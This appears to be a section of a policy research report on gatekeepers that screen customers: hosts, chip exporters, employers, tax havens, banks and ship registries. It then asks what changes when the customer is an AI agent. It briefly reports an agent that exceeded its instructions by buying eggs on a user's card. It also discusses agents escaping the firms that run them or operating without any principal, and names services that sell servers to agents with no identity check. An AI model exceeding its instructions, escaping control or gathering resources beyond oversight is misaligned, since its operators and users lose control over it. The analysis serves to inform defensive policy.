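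Prosecutors and police have also targeted the operators and their equipment. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports that a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses. In May 2026, European police took down First VPN Service, which hid the origin of ransomware gangs' traffic. The United States sanctioned it in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

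In October the FBI seized the domain of Virtualine, which had offered hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities". Virtualine had boasted of ignoring abuse, as Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. It had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to such hosts that researchers tracked in 2026, according to Kapko (2026) in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. But seizing a domain doesn't necessarily shut down the host's servers, and Virtualine also traded under at least five other names.

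The bulletproof hosting trade seems to have survived the damage to its older firms. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes a more fragmented market in which newcomers have replaced the dominant firms, and concludes that disruption has not reduced demand. Intel 471 sells information about cybercriminals, so it has some interest in reporting that the threat continues, but the movements of Stark and Aeza support its account. Fragmentation might still cause difficulty for customers, who have to trust a host with no reputation.

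Sanctions have a much greater effect on someone who can't change her name. Whittaker (2026) reports in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, her credit card and her Microsoft-hosted email after the US government sanctioned her in 2025. Companies with millions of customers can all screen for one name, but that screening misses a host that has just registered a new company. Whittaker sees the sanctions as an attempt to silence critics, and the case shows how much a government can harm an innocent person when coverage is nearly complete.

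### Large clusters of advanced chips

A small server is easy to find because thousands of firms can buy one and rent it out, but training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Even a permissive data centre therefore depends on very few suppliers.

The United States has long used this dependence against Chinese firms. By June 2026 a company headquartered in China needed a US licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. But it could rent chips owned by a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) partly closed this route by requiring applicants for certain chip licences to list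 remote users from China and seven other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its aim of stopping companies from countries such as China from training advanced models on American chips abroad. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, acts through the supplier:

1. A data centre in any country asks an exporter for advanced chips.
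2. The exporter has to find out whom the data centre serves.
3. If it knows that the chips will help provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries, it needs a licence.
4. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to check its own customers and may have to turn some away.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

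$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

Renting roughly 750 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip with the same total computing power, costs about $1.1 million a month if an H100 rents for $2 per hour, a plausible price. MaxiDed's customers were paying $35 for a virtual server, and the rule does not cover anyone renting on that scale.

A Chinese company could also try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several data centres, but the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to work as a single whole. Unlinked sites may escape the rule, but they are less useful for training one large model.

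A more serious gap is that the rule depends on what the exporter knows. Whether it applies depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a shell company bought without identification can conceal that. A customer spending a million dollars a month should attract closer attention than one renting a single server, although the banks in the shell-company experiments took little notice of a customer's size.

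The threat is also weaker for chips a data centre already has. A data centre that was serving such companies before the rule has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Foreign banks faced a similar choice under secondary sanctions. An operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips has a lot to lose, but one that expects to run its old chips until they wear out may prefer to keep collecting its Chinese customers' fees. Morrison Foerster also says some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

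The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. A data centre relying on this exemption must know both who its customers are and what they are running. The rule does not cover chips that contain no American technology.

The US government has tried to limit displacement by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter controls of their own. The EU took a similar step when it restricted exports to Kyrgyzstan as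 a whole.

The rule is too new to know how many data centres will comply. But premise 3 is much less secure for large clusters than for servers, because a few suppliers can require thousands of data centres to check their customers. Those checks could stop an agent only if it needs a large cluster. Under the current rule, they are also meant to identify companies headquartered in particular countries, so they would miss a customer with no headquarters.

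### Jobs under other people's names

A marketplace differs from a host because an agent would earn its money there. The closest human parallel is the North Koreans who take remote programming jobs under false identities. Sanctions forbid American firms to employ them, so coverage is complete on paper. In 2024 UN experts estimated that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

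American prosecutions give some idea of how many firms let them in. The figures come from the US Department of Justice.

| Case | American companies | Stolen identities | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman of Arizona, sentenced in July 2025 | 309 | 68 | Over $17 million |
| Scheme charged in Massachusetts in June 2025 | Over 100 | Over 80 | Over $5 million |
| Five guilty pleas announced in November 2025 | Over 136 | Over 18 | Over $2.2 million |

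The cases may overlap, so the rows can't be added up. In the first case, each company lost an average of about $55,000, and each stolen identity was used to get hired at four or five companies. Several of these employers were among the largest in the country and had ample means to check whom they hired. Their checks failed, though they did not mean to be permissive, and they had little reason to check again while a programmer delivered working code.

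The workers also apply for a very large number of jobs. The identity-management company Okta linked about 130 identities to more than 6,500 interviews at some 5,000 companies, or around 50 interviews per identity. If each interview had an independent 5% chance of leading to an offer, an applicant with 50 interviews would have a 92% chance of getting at least one. Okta's count does not show how often the workers were hired.

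Employers and platforms have since become more careful. In December 2025 Amazon's chief security officer said the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that such applications had risen by 27% a quarter during 2025. Microsoft suspended 3,000 email accounts that it connected with the workers. Neither figure measures how many got through. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases in which the workers got jobs in the year to mid-2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but nothing in the count suggests that the workers were running out of employers.

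There are also signs of displacement. Google's security researchers reported in April 2025 that the workers were increasingly seeking jobs in Europe as the United States became more difficult for them. European employers may have heard less about the problem, and American prosecutors can't easily reach accomplices in Europe.

Accomplices may be the weakest point in these schemes. The workers are mostly beyond the reach of American courts, but they have relied on people elsewhere to help them pass as someone else. Chapman received eight and a half years in prison. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who supplied stolen identities that helped workers get jobs at 40 American companies, received five years in February 2026. Accomplices are harder to replace than employers, because a rejected applicant can try another company the same afternoon but has to find someone willing to risk prison to take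 Chapman's place.

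## How near to full coverage have governments come offshore?

Customers refused in one country have often been accepted in another, for example by a bank in Bishkek or an employer in Europe. Governments can try to prevent this by getting every country to adopt the same rule, and they have probably come closest with money held abroad. A French resident with an account in Geneva owes French tax on the interest, but for most of the twentieth century France had little chance of learning that the account existed. Here, a tax haven means a country whose banks offered foreigners this kind of secrecy, and anyone who wanted to hide money needed only one such country.

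### Three hundred treaties in nine months

At a summit in April 2009, the G20 group of large economies told each tax haven to sign at least twelve treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions. The OECD had been asking for such treaties since the late 1990s, and most havens had declined. After the summit, they signed more than 300 by the end of 2009.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014) explain in *The End of Bank Secrecy* that the treaties were weak. A country had to request information about a named taxpayer and give good grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also easily meet the target of twelve treaties by signing with one another, as they did for almost a third of their treaties in 2009. By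 mid-2011, about 1,000 of roughly 11,000 possible pairs of countries could exchange information.

Johannesen and Zucman tested what this partial coverage did to deposits. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential quarterly figures from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, showing how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens. They estimated the equation

$$\log D_{ijq} = \alpha + \beta S_{ijq} + \gamma_{ij} + \theta_q + \varepsilon_{ijq},$$

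where $D_{ijq}$ is the deposits that residents of country $i$ hold in haven $j$ in quarter $q$, and $S_{ijq}$ is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 if they don't. The term $\gamma_{ij}$ removes the effect of anything permanent about the pair, such as a common language, and $\theta_q$ removes whatever affects all havens at once, such as a financial crisis. What remains, $\beta$, measures how deposits changed after a treaty compared with pairs that had none. It came out at −0.116, which means a fall of about 11%. Some of the deposits belong to companies with nothing to hide, so if tax evaders own half of them, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22%.

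Most of this money seems to have gone to other havens. When a country signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, and didn't rise in havens that had one. Averaged over all the other havens, the increase was 0.6%. This increase applied to many havens at once, so if the new treaty partner had held a twentieth of the country's haven deposits, the gains elsewhere would have roughly equalled the loss.

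The totals tell the same story. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits fell by 15% between 2007 and 2011, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits grew by 60%. Havens as a group held about $2.7 trillion throughout. Johannesen and Zucman also describe a wealth manager, secretly taped while advising one of France's richest people on two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. (The money went back to France after the tapes became public.)

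The evidence for displacement is good but not conclusive. Deposits that banks hold with each other have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and the treaties had no effect on them, so an unrelated trend is less likely to explain the result. But when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for every yearly change in both the saving countries and the havens, they could no longer detect the shift. They also observed only deposits, which made up about a quarter of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks.

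A tax haven that signed twelve treaties escaped the blacklist, and signing a thirteenth would have driven customers away. The G20's target therefore gave havens a reason to stop at partial coverage. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement binding everyone at once would work better than treaties signed one at a time.

### Automatic reports

In September 2013 the G20 endorsed the automatic exchange of information about foreigners' financial accounts. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published the following year, a bank must establish where each customer lives for tax purposes. If the customer is a company with mainly passive income, such as interest and dividends, the bank must also identify its owners. Every year the bank reports the balance and income of foreigners' accounts to its own government, whether or not anyone suspects the customers, and that government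 passes the information to the customers' home countries.

Exchanges began in 2017, and Switzerland and most other large havens joined in 2018. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 125 participating tax administrations by 2025. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) reports that the information covers about 111 million accounts a year, holding about €11 trillion.

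The United States does not take part. Under its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), it receives information on Americans' accounts abroad but sends less in return. Some countries get nothing, and American banks need not report who owns a company that has an account. A foreigner willing to buy a shell company could therefore still keep an unreported account in the world's largest financial centre.

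Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that foreigners' deposits in havens fell by about $45 billion, or 11.5%, soon after the standard was introduced, while their deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. The two sums are close enough to suggest that money moved from havens to the United States, but the American increase is larger than the fall in havens, so at least some of it must have come from elsewhere.

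The American gain is clearer over a longer period. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023. The US share had grown from 2% in 2001 to 10%, and Hong Kong's from 4% to 20%. Switzerland's share had fallen from almost half before the financial crisis to 22%. Secrecy is only one possible reason for these shifts, because Hong Kong takes part in automatic exchange and Asia has produced many new millionaires.

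### What the Danish tax office could see

Offshore wealth has stayed at around 10% of world output since 2001, with no apparent change in response to either the treaties or automatic exchange. That total includes accounts the tax authorities know about, so it doesn't measure evasion. Finding out how much evasion remained required comparing the banks' reports with the owners' tax returns.

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, did this for Denmark, which receives about 650,000 reports a year. They first looked at money that people had brought home before the reports started. Using Danish banks' records of transfers from abroad, they compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with transfers from haven accounts held by others, such as employers. The two moved together until 2012. After the announcement in 2013, transfers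 from people's own accounts grew by 150% relative to the others, and almost all of that growth came from the richest 1%.

Boas and colleagues estimate that, of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden, about 40% came back to Denmark and owners began to declare another 20%. The tax office could see a further 10% that owners still didn't declare. Together these changes reduced what the researchers call the offshore tax gap by about 70%. That undeclared 10% is only potential revenue, because someone still has to audit the taxpayers and the reports contain many mistakes.

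To estimate how often banks fail to report accounts, the researchers looked for Danes who had sent money to or from their own account in the same foreign country two years running. These people must have had an account between the transfers, so a report should exist. After allowing for reports that Danish officials couldn't match to a person, about 30% of the account holders had no report. Those without one held 17% of the group's foreign wealth, so the unreported accounts were probably smaller than average. The true share could be higher or lower, because a careful evader would avoid transfers that a Danish bank records.

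The worldwide estimate relies heavily on these results. In the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023) estimate that untaxed offshore wealth fell by a factor of about three in less than ten years. In their central scenario, about a quarter of offshore wealth still escaped tax, an amount equal to roughly 3% of world output. Parrinello, in a review from the same institute, explains that the scenarios are based on the Danish case and warns that other countries may not see such a large reduction. Denmark has a capable tax office and relatively little money offshore.

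Evidence from elsewhere supports the direction more than the exact size. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) finds that people in Norway who became rich after automatic exchange began were much less likely to move money to offshore banks than those who became rich earlier. It also finds no increase in the use of complicated ownership structures. But *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy* (Boas, Collin and colleagues) compares the reports with estimates of offshore wealth and finds coverage rates from 38% to 93%, depending on the country.

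This comparison does not quite show that partial coverage moves evasion and near-complete coverage ends most of it, because the later rule was also much stronger. A treaty that lets officials ask about one named person would have deterred few people even if all 11,000 pairs had signed. Still, most of the money in Denmark came home or was declared on a tax return even though the United States, a large holdout, was still available. Many evaders presumably found a new American account, a shell company and the risk of discovery more trouble than the tax.

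### What remains outside

Coverage also depends on where the customer comes from. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) reports that close to 100% of the offshore wealth of people in North America, Europe and Central Asia falls under some form of automatic exchange. But 48% of the offshore wealth of people in the Middle East and North Africa is not covered, nor is 37% in sub-Saharan Africa. Many poor countries get no reports because a country has to send information to receive it, and they lack the staff and secure systems to do so.

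A single holdout can greatly reduce coverage for a particular region. In Latin America, information exchange nominally covers 76% of residents' offshore wealth, but coverage drops to 44% if wealth held in the United States counts as secret, which Godar and Vergara consider a realistic possibility.

Even in participating countries, the bank that holds an account may not be the one that has to report it. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin used leaked accounts from a bank in the Isle of Man and found that the rules exempted it from reporting 81% of the wealth of customers living in participating countries, because the duty passed to smaller firms such as investment funds and trust companies. Customers owned or controlled some of these firms, which left them responsible for reporting on themselves.

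Shell companies cause trouble here, as they do for banks. Parrinello reports that several tax offices could match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but that the rate for passive companies' accounts in Denmark and Britain was only 60%. A company can also describe itself as an active business, whose owners the bank doesn't have to report, and a bank with little fear of inspection has no strong reason to challenge the claim.

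Other customers moved their money into different assets or got a new passport. The standard covers bank accounts and securities but not houses, and about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property. Some small countries sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and a bank that is shown the new passport may send its report to the wrong government. By January 2026, 75 countries had promised to exchange information on cryptocurrency, and 50 had promised to do so on property.

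Parrinello also cites research finding that strong enforcement of the standard by the havens themselves raised the return of money by up to 73%, while customers did not respond to weak enforcement. A haven can therefore be a full participant formally and still be a permissive counterparty. It has some reason to enforce the standard weakly, since the tax its banks help to recover belongs to another country.

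### Twenty-five years of new laws

The same gap between written rules and practice appears in the rules against money laundering, which are older and broader. The Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows dataset records the relevant laws of 61 jurisdictions for every year from 1990 to 2015, including those on bank secrecy, suspicious transaction reports and company ownership. By design, it does not measure compliance.

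On that measure, Findley and colleagues, who compare the dataset with their shell-company experiments, find that even the worst performers of 2015 had stricter laws overall than most of the best performers of 1990. The large rich countries moved first and had made most of their reforms by 2000. They then put pressure on the offshore centres, and by 2015 many of these had stricter written laws than the rich countries. That helps to explain why anonymous companies were hardest to buy from agents in offshore centres. But a burst of new laws on company ownership in 2012 and 2013 made no visible difference to the results of the second round of experiments.

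The United States was the most important outlier, because its firms behaved much worse than its laws would suggest. British firms also did somewhat worse than Britain's laws would suggest, and worse than firms in several of its overseas territories. The countries with the most power to demand strictness from others were among those with the weakest practice at home, and nobody could put the same pressure on them.

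The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades countries separately on their laws and on how effective those laws are. FATF (2022) put the overall compliance of countries' laws at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. Just over half of the 120 countries it had assessed had adequate laws on identifying the owners of companies, and only 9% were applying them effectively. For the measures that banks and other private firms take against money laundering, 97% of countries received one of the two lowest effectiveness grades. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, had said that "everyone is doing badly" on money laundering.

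A country can get a low grade because its supervisors impose small fines, even if most of its banks ask for passports, so these grades should not be read as acceptance rates. FATF has also begun a new round of evaluations under a revised method, with the first reports appearing in 2025, so later grades will not be strictly comparable.

FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency firms in 2018 and 2019, and compliance figures for this recent addition are available for 2026. Notabene, a company that sells compliance software to such firms, reports that the share of countries with largely compliant laws rose from 29% to 34% in a year. Only one country was fully compliant, while 43% were partly compliant and 22% were not compliant. These figures cover countries' laws, and in the older parts of the system compliance in law was well ahead of compliance in practice.

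FATF relies mainly on publicity. It keeps a black list of countries with serious failings, on which Iran and North Korea have long appeared, and a grey list of countries that have promised to improve. The United States has never been on either. Banks tend to be more careful with customers from listed countries, so a listing costs a country money without anyone passing a law. At its June 2026 meeting, FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list, according to its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). It also announced that Bulgaria, which made its promise in October 2023, had substantially finished its programme and now awaits a visit to check that the reforms are real. This took two years and eight months, even though Bulgaria is a member of the European Union and had every reason to cooperate.

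The table sets out how long each level of coverage took.

| Rule | Start | Coverage reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank information on request | OECD campaign, late 1990s | About 9% of possible links, mid-2011 | Over ten years |
| Automatic exchange of bank information | G20 endorsement, 2013 | Over 100 countries, without the United States, 2018 | Five years |
| Laws against money laundering | Founding of FATF, 1989 | 76% compliance on paper, 2022 | 33 years |
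| Effective identification of company owners | FATF standard, 2003 | 9% of countries, 2022 | 19 years |
| Laws on cryptocurrency firms | FATF standard, 2018–19 | About 35% fully or largely compliant, 2026 | Seven to eight years |

Automatic exchange is the exception, and it had unusual advantages. Finance ministries wanted the revenue, and many banks had just built systems to identify and report foreign customers because the United States had threatened to penalize those that didn't.

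### Thirty per cent of American income

That penalty is the core of FATCA, which Congress passed in 2010. Almost every sizeable bank in the world owns American shares and bonds, for itself or for its customers. If a bank does not agree to report its American customers, whoever pays it interest and dividends on those holdings must withhold 30% for the US tax authority.

A haven's government need not cooperate at all, though its secrecy laws may have to change before its banks can. The only people who must act are those who make the payments, and most of them are in the United States or want to stay on good terms with it. Suppose a bank receives income $Y$ from American securities each year and earns a profit $F$ from keeping its American customers secret. Secrecy is worth keeping only if

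$$F > 0.3Y.$$

Banks that served Russia made a similar comparison under secondary sanctions, but they could hope that nobody would notice. Here the loss is almost certain and recurs with every payment. A bank with $500 million in American bonds at 4% would lose 30% of its interest, or $6 million a year, and its honest customers would probably leave if their dividends shrank by the same share.

The first FATCA reports arrived in 2015, five years after the law passed, and Boas and colleagues note that almost all financial institutions have agreed to share information. Accounts in havens reported to the US tax authority hold wealth equal to 9.4% of American output. The United States thus got about as much cooperation for itself by threat as the other hundred countries later got by agreement.

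The penalty doesn't affect a bank with no American investments, so the rule fails where sanctions do, among small and isolated banks. The penalty is also milder than Congress intended. The law originally covered the full proceeds when a bank sold American securities, which would have put $150 million at risk in the example instead of $6 million a year, but the Treasury moved to drop that part in 2018. Some banks found it cheaper to refuse Americans than to report them, so people who had lived abroad for decades lost ordinary accounts.

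*Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* argues that a similar penalty would push more countries and banks into the Common Reporting Standard. That would probably work on small holdouts, but the largest holdout is the United States, and a government that taxed payments to American banks would have to expect retaliation.

### A tax that somebody else can collect

Something very similar happened to the global minimum tax. Multinational companies can often report their profits in a low-tax country where they do little business. Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that the share of foreign profits shifted to tax havens rose from 4% to 34% over that period. In 2021, more than 140 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax everywhere.

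The agreement's authors expected some countries to stay out, so they specified who collects the tax if another country doesn't. Suppose a group makes $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside deductions for real activity there, $10 million is missing:

1. The haven may collect the $10 million itself through a domestic minimum tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company has its headquarters may collect it.
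3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group has staff and property may divide the amount among themselves.

A haven that keeps its low rate no longer saves the company any money and lets another government collect the $10 million. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals from 2025. The third step, the backstop, works because the company needs to operate in large markets. If enough of them apply it, neither the haven nor the home country has to agree. The company can still find a permissive counterparty, in this case a country that will tax it at 5%, but it gains nothing from the lower rate.

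The home country could still object, however, and the United States was powerful enough to win an exemption. American multinationals account for about 40% of the world's profit shifting, according to the *Global Tax Evasion Report* by Alstadsæter and colleagues. In 2025 Congress considered a new tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. The other members of the G7 agreed in June to exempt US-headquartered groups, and Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. It frees American groups from the second and third steps, but a haven may still charge its own minimum tax on their subsidiaries.

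Havens that have introduced such a tax may well keep it, since it brings in revenue. But if one cuts its rate for American companies, other countries can no longer collect the difference under these rules. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at a minimum rate, but it lets them average the tax they pay in high-tax and low-tax countries, so profits in a haven can be taxed at less than that minimum.

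The minimum tax had large loopholes even before 2026. A company can pay less than 15% where it has enough employees and factories, and certain tax credits don't count against the minimum. The 2023 report also counted a temporary exemption for American groups' domestic profits. It estimated that a 15% tax without loopholes would raise more than 9% of the world's corporate tax revenue, and that the tax as it then stood would raise less than 5%. The temporary exemption accounted for about one and a half percentage points of the difference. The rule could work despite a holdout the size of Bermuda, but not despite one that could penalize other countries for collecting the tax.

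### Inspecting the ship whatever its flag

A lax ship registry is the maritime equivalent of a haven. Every merchant ship is supposed to be registered in a country and fly its flag, and that country is responsible for the ship's safety. But owners can choose almost any registry, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. An owner whom Norway would refuse can therefore register the ship in a country with looser requirements.

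To get round this, fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's coasts. An inspector goes on board, checks the certificates, hull, lifeboats and crew, and can hold the ship until its owner repairs any faults. A ship that inspectors detain repeatedly may lose access to every port in the region. The main safety conventions also require ports to give no better treatment to ships from countries that haven't signed.

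Ports can act without the registries' cooperation. Their power comes from the trade they control. A tanker that earns $40,000 a day, for example, loses $400,000 if it is detained for ten days. Inspectors also choose ships partly by their flag's record, so ships from a lax registry face more inspections. This reverses the usual incentive to choose the laxest gatekeeper.

Tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil have tested the system severely. By the end of 2025 the EU had barred nearly 600 of them from its ports and from European services. Large registries such as Panama's began to expel listed ships, which moved to smaller registries in countries such as Gabon, the Comoros and Gambia. Some of those registries have since expelled them too, including Gambia's, which struck off 72 tankers in November 2025 over fraudulent certificates.

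Many owners then stopped looking for a registry and falsely claimed one. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research organisation in Helsinki, counted 113 tankers in the Russian trade that flew a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. Expulsion from registries had come close to complete coverage for these vessels, but they kept sailing because they could operate without a valid registration. Customers bypass banks in a similar way when they use a cryptocurrency wallet instead.

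A tanker needs a port at each end of its voyage. The tankers in question load in Russia or Iran and unload mostly in China and India, so they pass European inspectors without stopping. A false flag exposes them to a different risk, because a warship may board a vessel that has no nationality. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which was sailing without a valid flag, and found dozens of faults. It released the ship about two weeks later, after the crew had fixed them. A navy can inspect a few ships like this, but hundreds pass through the Baltic.

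A refusal by the receiving port does more damage. In January 2025 Shandong Port Group told its terminals in eastern China, which had been taking much of China's Iranian oil imports, to turn away tankers under US sanctions. China does not recognise those sanctions, so the company was presumably protecting its other business. Oil continued to arrive through other terminals and on ships the United States had not yet listed, but traders had to find and pay for those ships.

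Ports have one advantage over banks and web hosts in keeping such customers out. Every large merchant ship has a number that stays with its hull until it is scrapped, even if its name, owner and flag change, so ports can keep a ship on a blacklist however many shell companies it passes through. Some tankers have responded by broadcasting the numbers of ships that no longer exist. This can mislead someone tracking them from a distance, but it is much less likely to fool an inspector who boards the ship and reads the number on the hull.

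## What changes when the customer is an AI agent?

A merchant ship keeps the same identification number for its whole life, but an AI agent has no identifier that permanent for a blacklist to use. The same program can run on any suitable computer and under any account name, and several copies can run at once. An agent may also have nobody behind it, whereas every customer in the earlier cases was a person, a company with people in it, or a state.

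### Who answers for the agent

An agent with a responsible principal uses that principal's accounts, much as an employee uses a company card. The bank has already accepted the principal and makes no separate decision about the agent. The agent may still exceed its instructions. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen on the journalist's card for $31.43. But the card company knew whom to bill, and the journalist could complain to a known company. Banks still have to decide whether the principal is an acceptable customer, and they do this as well or as badly as before. These principals resemble the honest importers in Bishkek and the Somali families, who suffered when banks refused customers too broadly.

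An agent with a malicious principal resembles most of the historical cases. The owner of a shell company, the pill seller and the North Korean programmer were all people hiding from a gatekeeper. An agent makes the principal's work cheaper, but the principal is still a person the police can arrest.

A careless principal is harder to classify. People who give an agent a goal and a bank card, then stop paying attention, will pass an identity check with a genuine passport. The closest parallel is the nominee director who fronts hundreds of companies without knowing what they do. Monitoring such a customer's account helps more than the initial identity check, which does little.

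An agent with no principal has no real precedent, since even a tanker under a false flag has a captain and an owner. An agent could end up without a principal if it escapes from the firm that runs it, or if a developer releases it on purpose and walks away, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls "launch-and-detach". Fines and prison can't deter a customer with nobody behind it, so the existing evidence about deterring customers is mostly uninformative here. But a clerk who never asks for the owner's name won't ask an agent for it either, so the measured acceptance rates, which reflect gatekeepers' own habits, are still informative.

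Agents can also move between these cases. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects early versions to share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of the surplus, since developers want an income. An investigator could then trace the money to a person. Conversely, an agent without a principal could pay someone to act as one. The paper mentions RentaHuman, a marketplace where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Anyone who opened a bank account for such an agent would be in much the same position as the North Korean programmers' accomplices.

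### Terms on offer in late 2026

Most firms that now seek AI agents as customers require a person or organization that the agent acts for. In April 2026 Cloudflare, which once protected Kiwi Farms, began letting agents open hosting accounts, register domains and start paid subscriptions. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and supplies a payment token, so the agent never receives the card number (Cloudflare, 2026).

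The same month, the American financial technology company Meow began letting agents open and run business bank accounts. The company's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), says that an agent can apply for an account, complete the identity check and send wires. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), by the Meow investor Archetype, describes a trial in which the agent did most of the work but a human still had to sign off on the verification documents. According to The Paypers, agents can't move money on their own by default.

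Callsign, which sells fraud controls to banks, reports that the broker Robinhood began letting agents trade shares and spend on a virtual card in late May, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June. Both services work through a customer's own account.

Two services require less from their customers. Since June, an agent has been able to put a website on Cloudflare's network without an account, but Cloudflare deletes the site after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. In early 2026, the cryptocurrency publication Bankless described Conway Cloud, a marketplace that sold servers and the use of AI models for stablecoins, with no identity check. Conway Cloud comes closest to being a permissive counterparty designed for agents.

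| Service | What an agent can do | Person behind it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare with Stripe | Open an account, buy domains, run sites | A signed-in Stripe user | $100 a month per provider, by default |
| Meow | Apply for and run a business bank account | A human who signs off the documents | No unilateral transfers, by default |
| Cloudflare temporary account | Put a site online | None needed | 60 minutes unless a person claims it |
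| Conway Cloud | Rent servers and use models | None needed | What the agent can pay |

The card networks have chosen registration. Visa requires firms that provide agent payments to register with it and to verify and record the user's instruction. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes single-purpose card tokens on which the user can set spending limits, and notes that some schemes admit only registered agents. Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

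American liability rules also assume a principal. According to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), customers who give an agent their bank credentials are generally liable for its payments, including ones they didn't intend. They can avoid liability if they had told the bank they were withdrawing permission, or if the bank broke its own security procedures. Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. The law doesn't settle what an agent's provider owes a user when the agent does more than the user authorized. Banks may forbid customers to use their cards and accounts through agents.

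Some people in the industry think even more is unsettled. Faulkner, in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, sees no established way to divide the loss when somebody hijacks a customer's agent. His company, Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, asked 500 fraud, risk and security managers who should be liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Of their answers, 39% named the AI provider, 20% customers, 14% merchants and 11% banks. These are opinions, and Goodwin's reading of the statutes is the better guide to what a court would decide today.

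None of these rules fits an agent without a principal. US law can't hold the agent itself responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, and no customer has given it credentials. The loss therefore stays with the bank, the merchant or the victim. This gives a bank its own financial reason to ask who is behind an agent, which the permissive banks in Tallinn and Riga largely lacked. A host that takes payment in advance has much less reason to ask.

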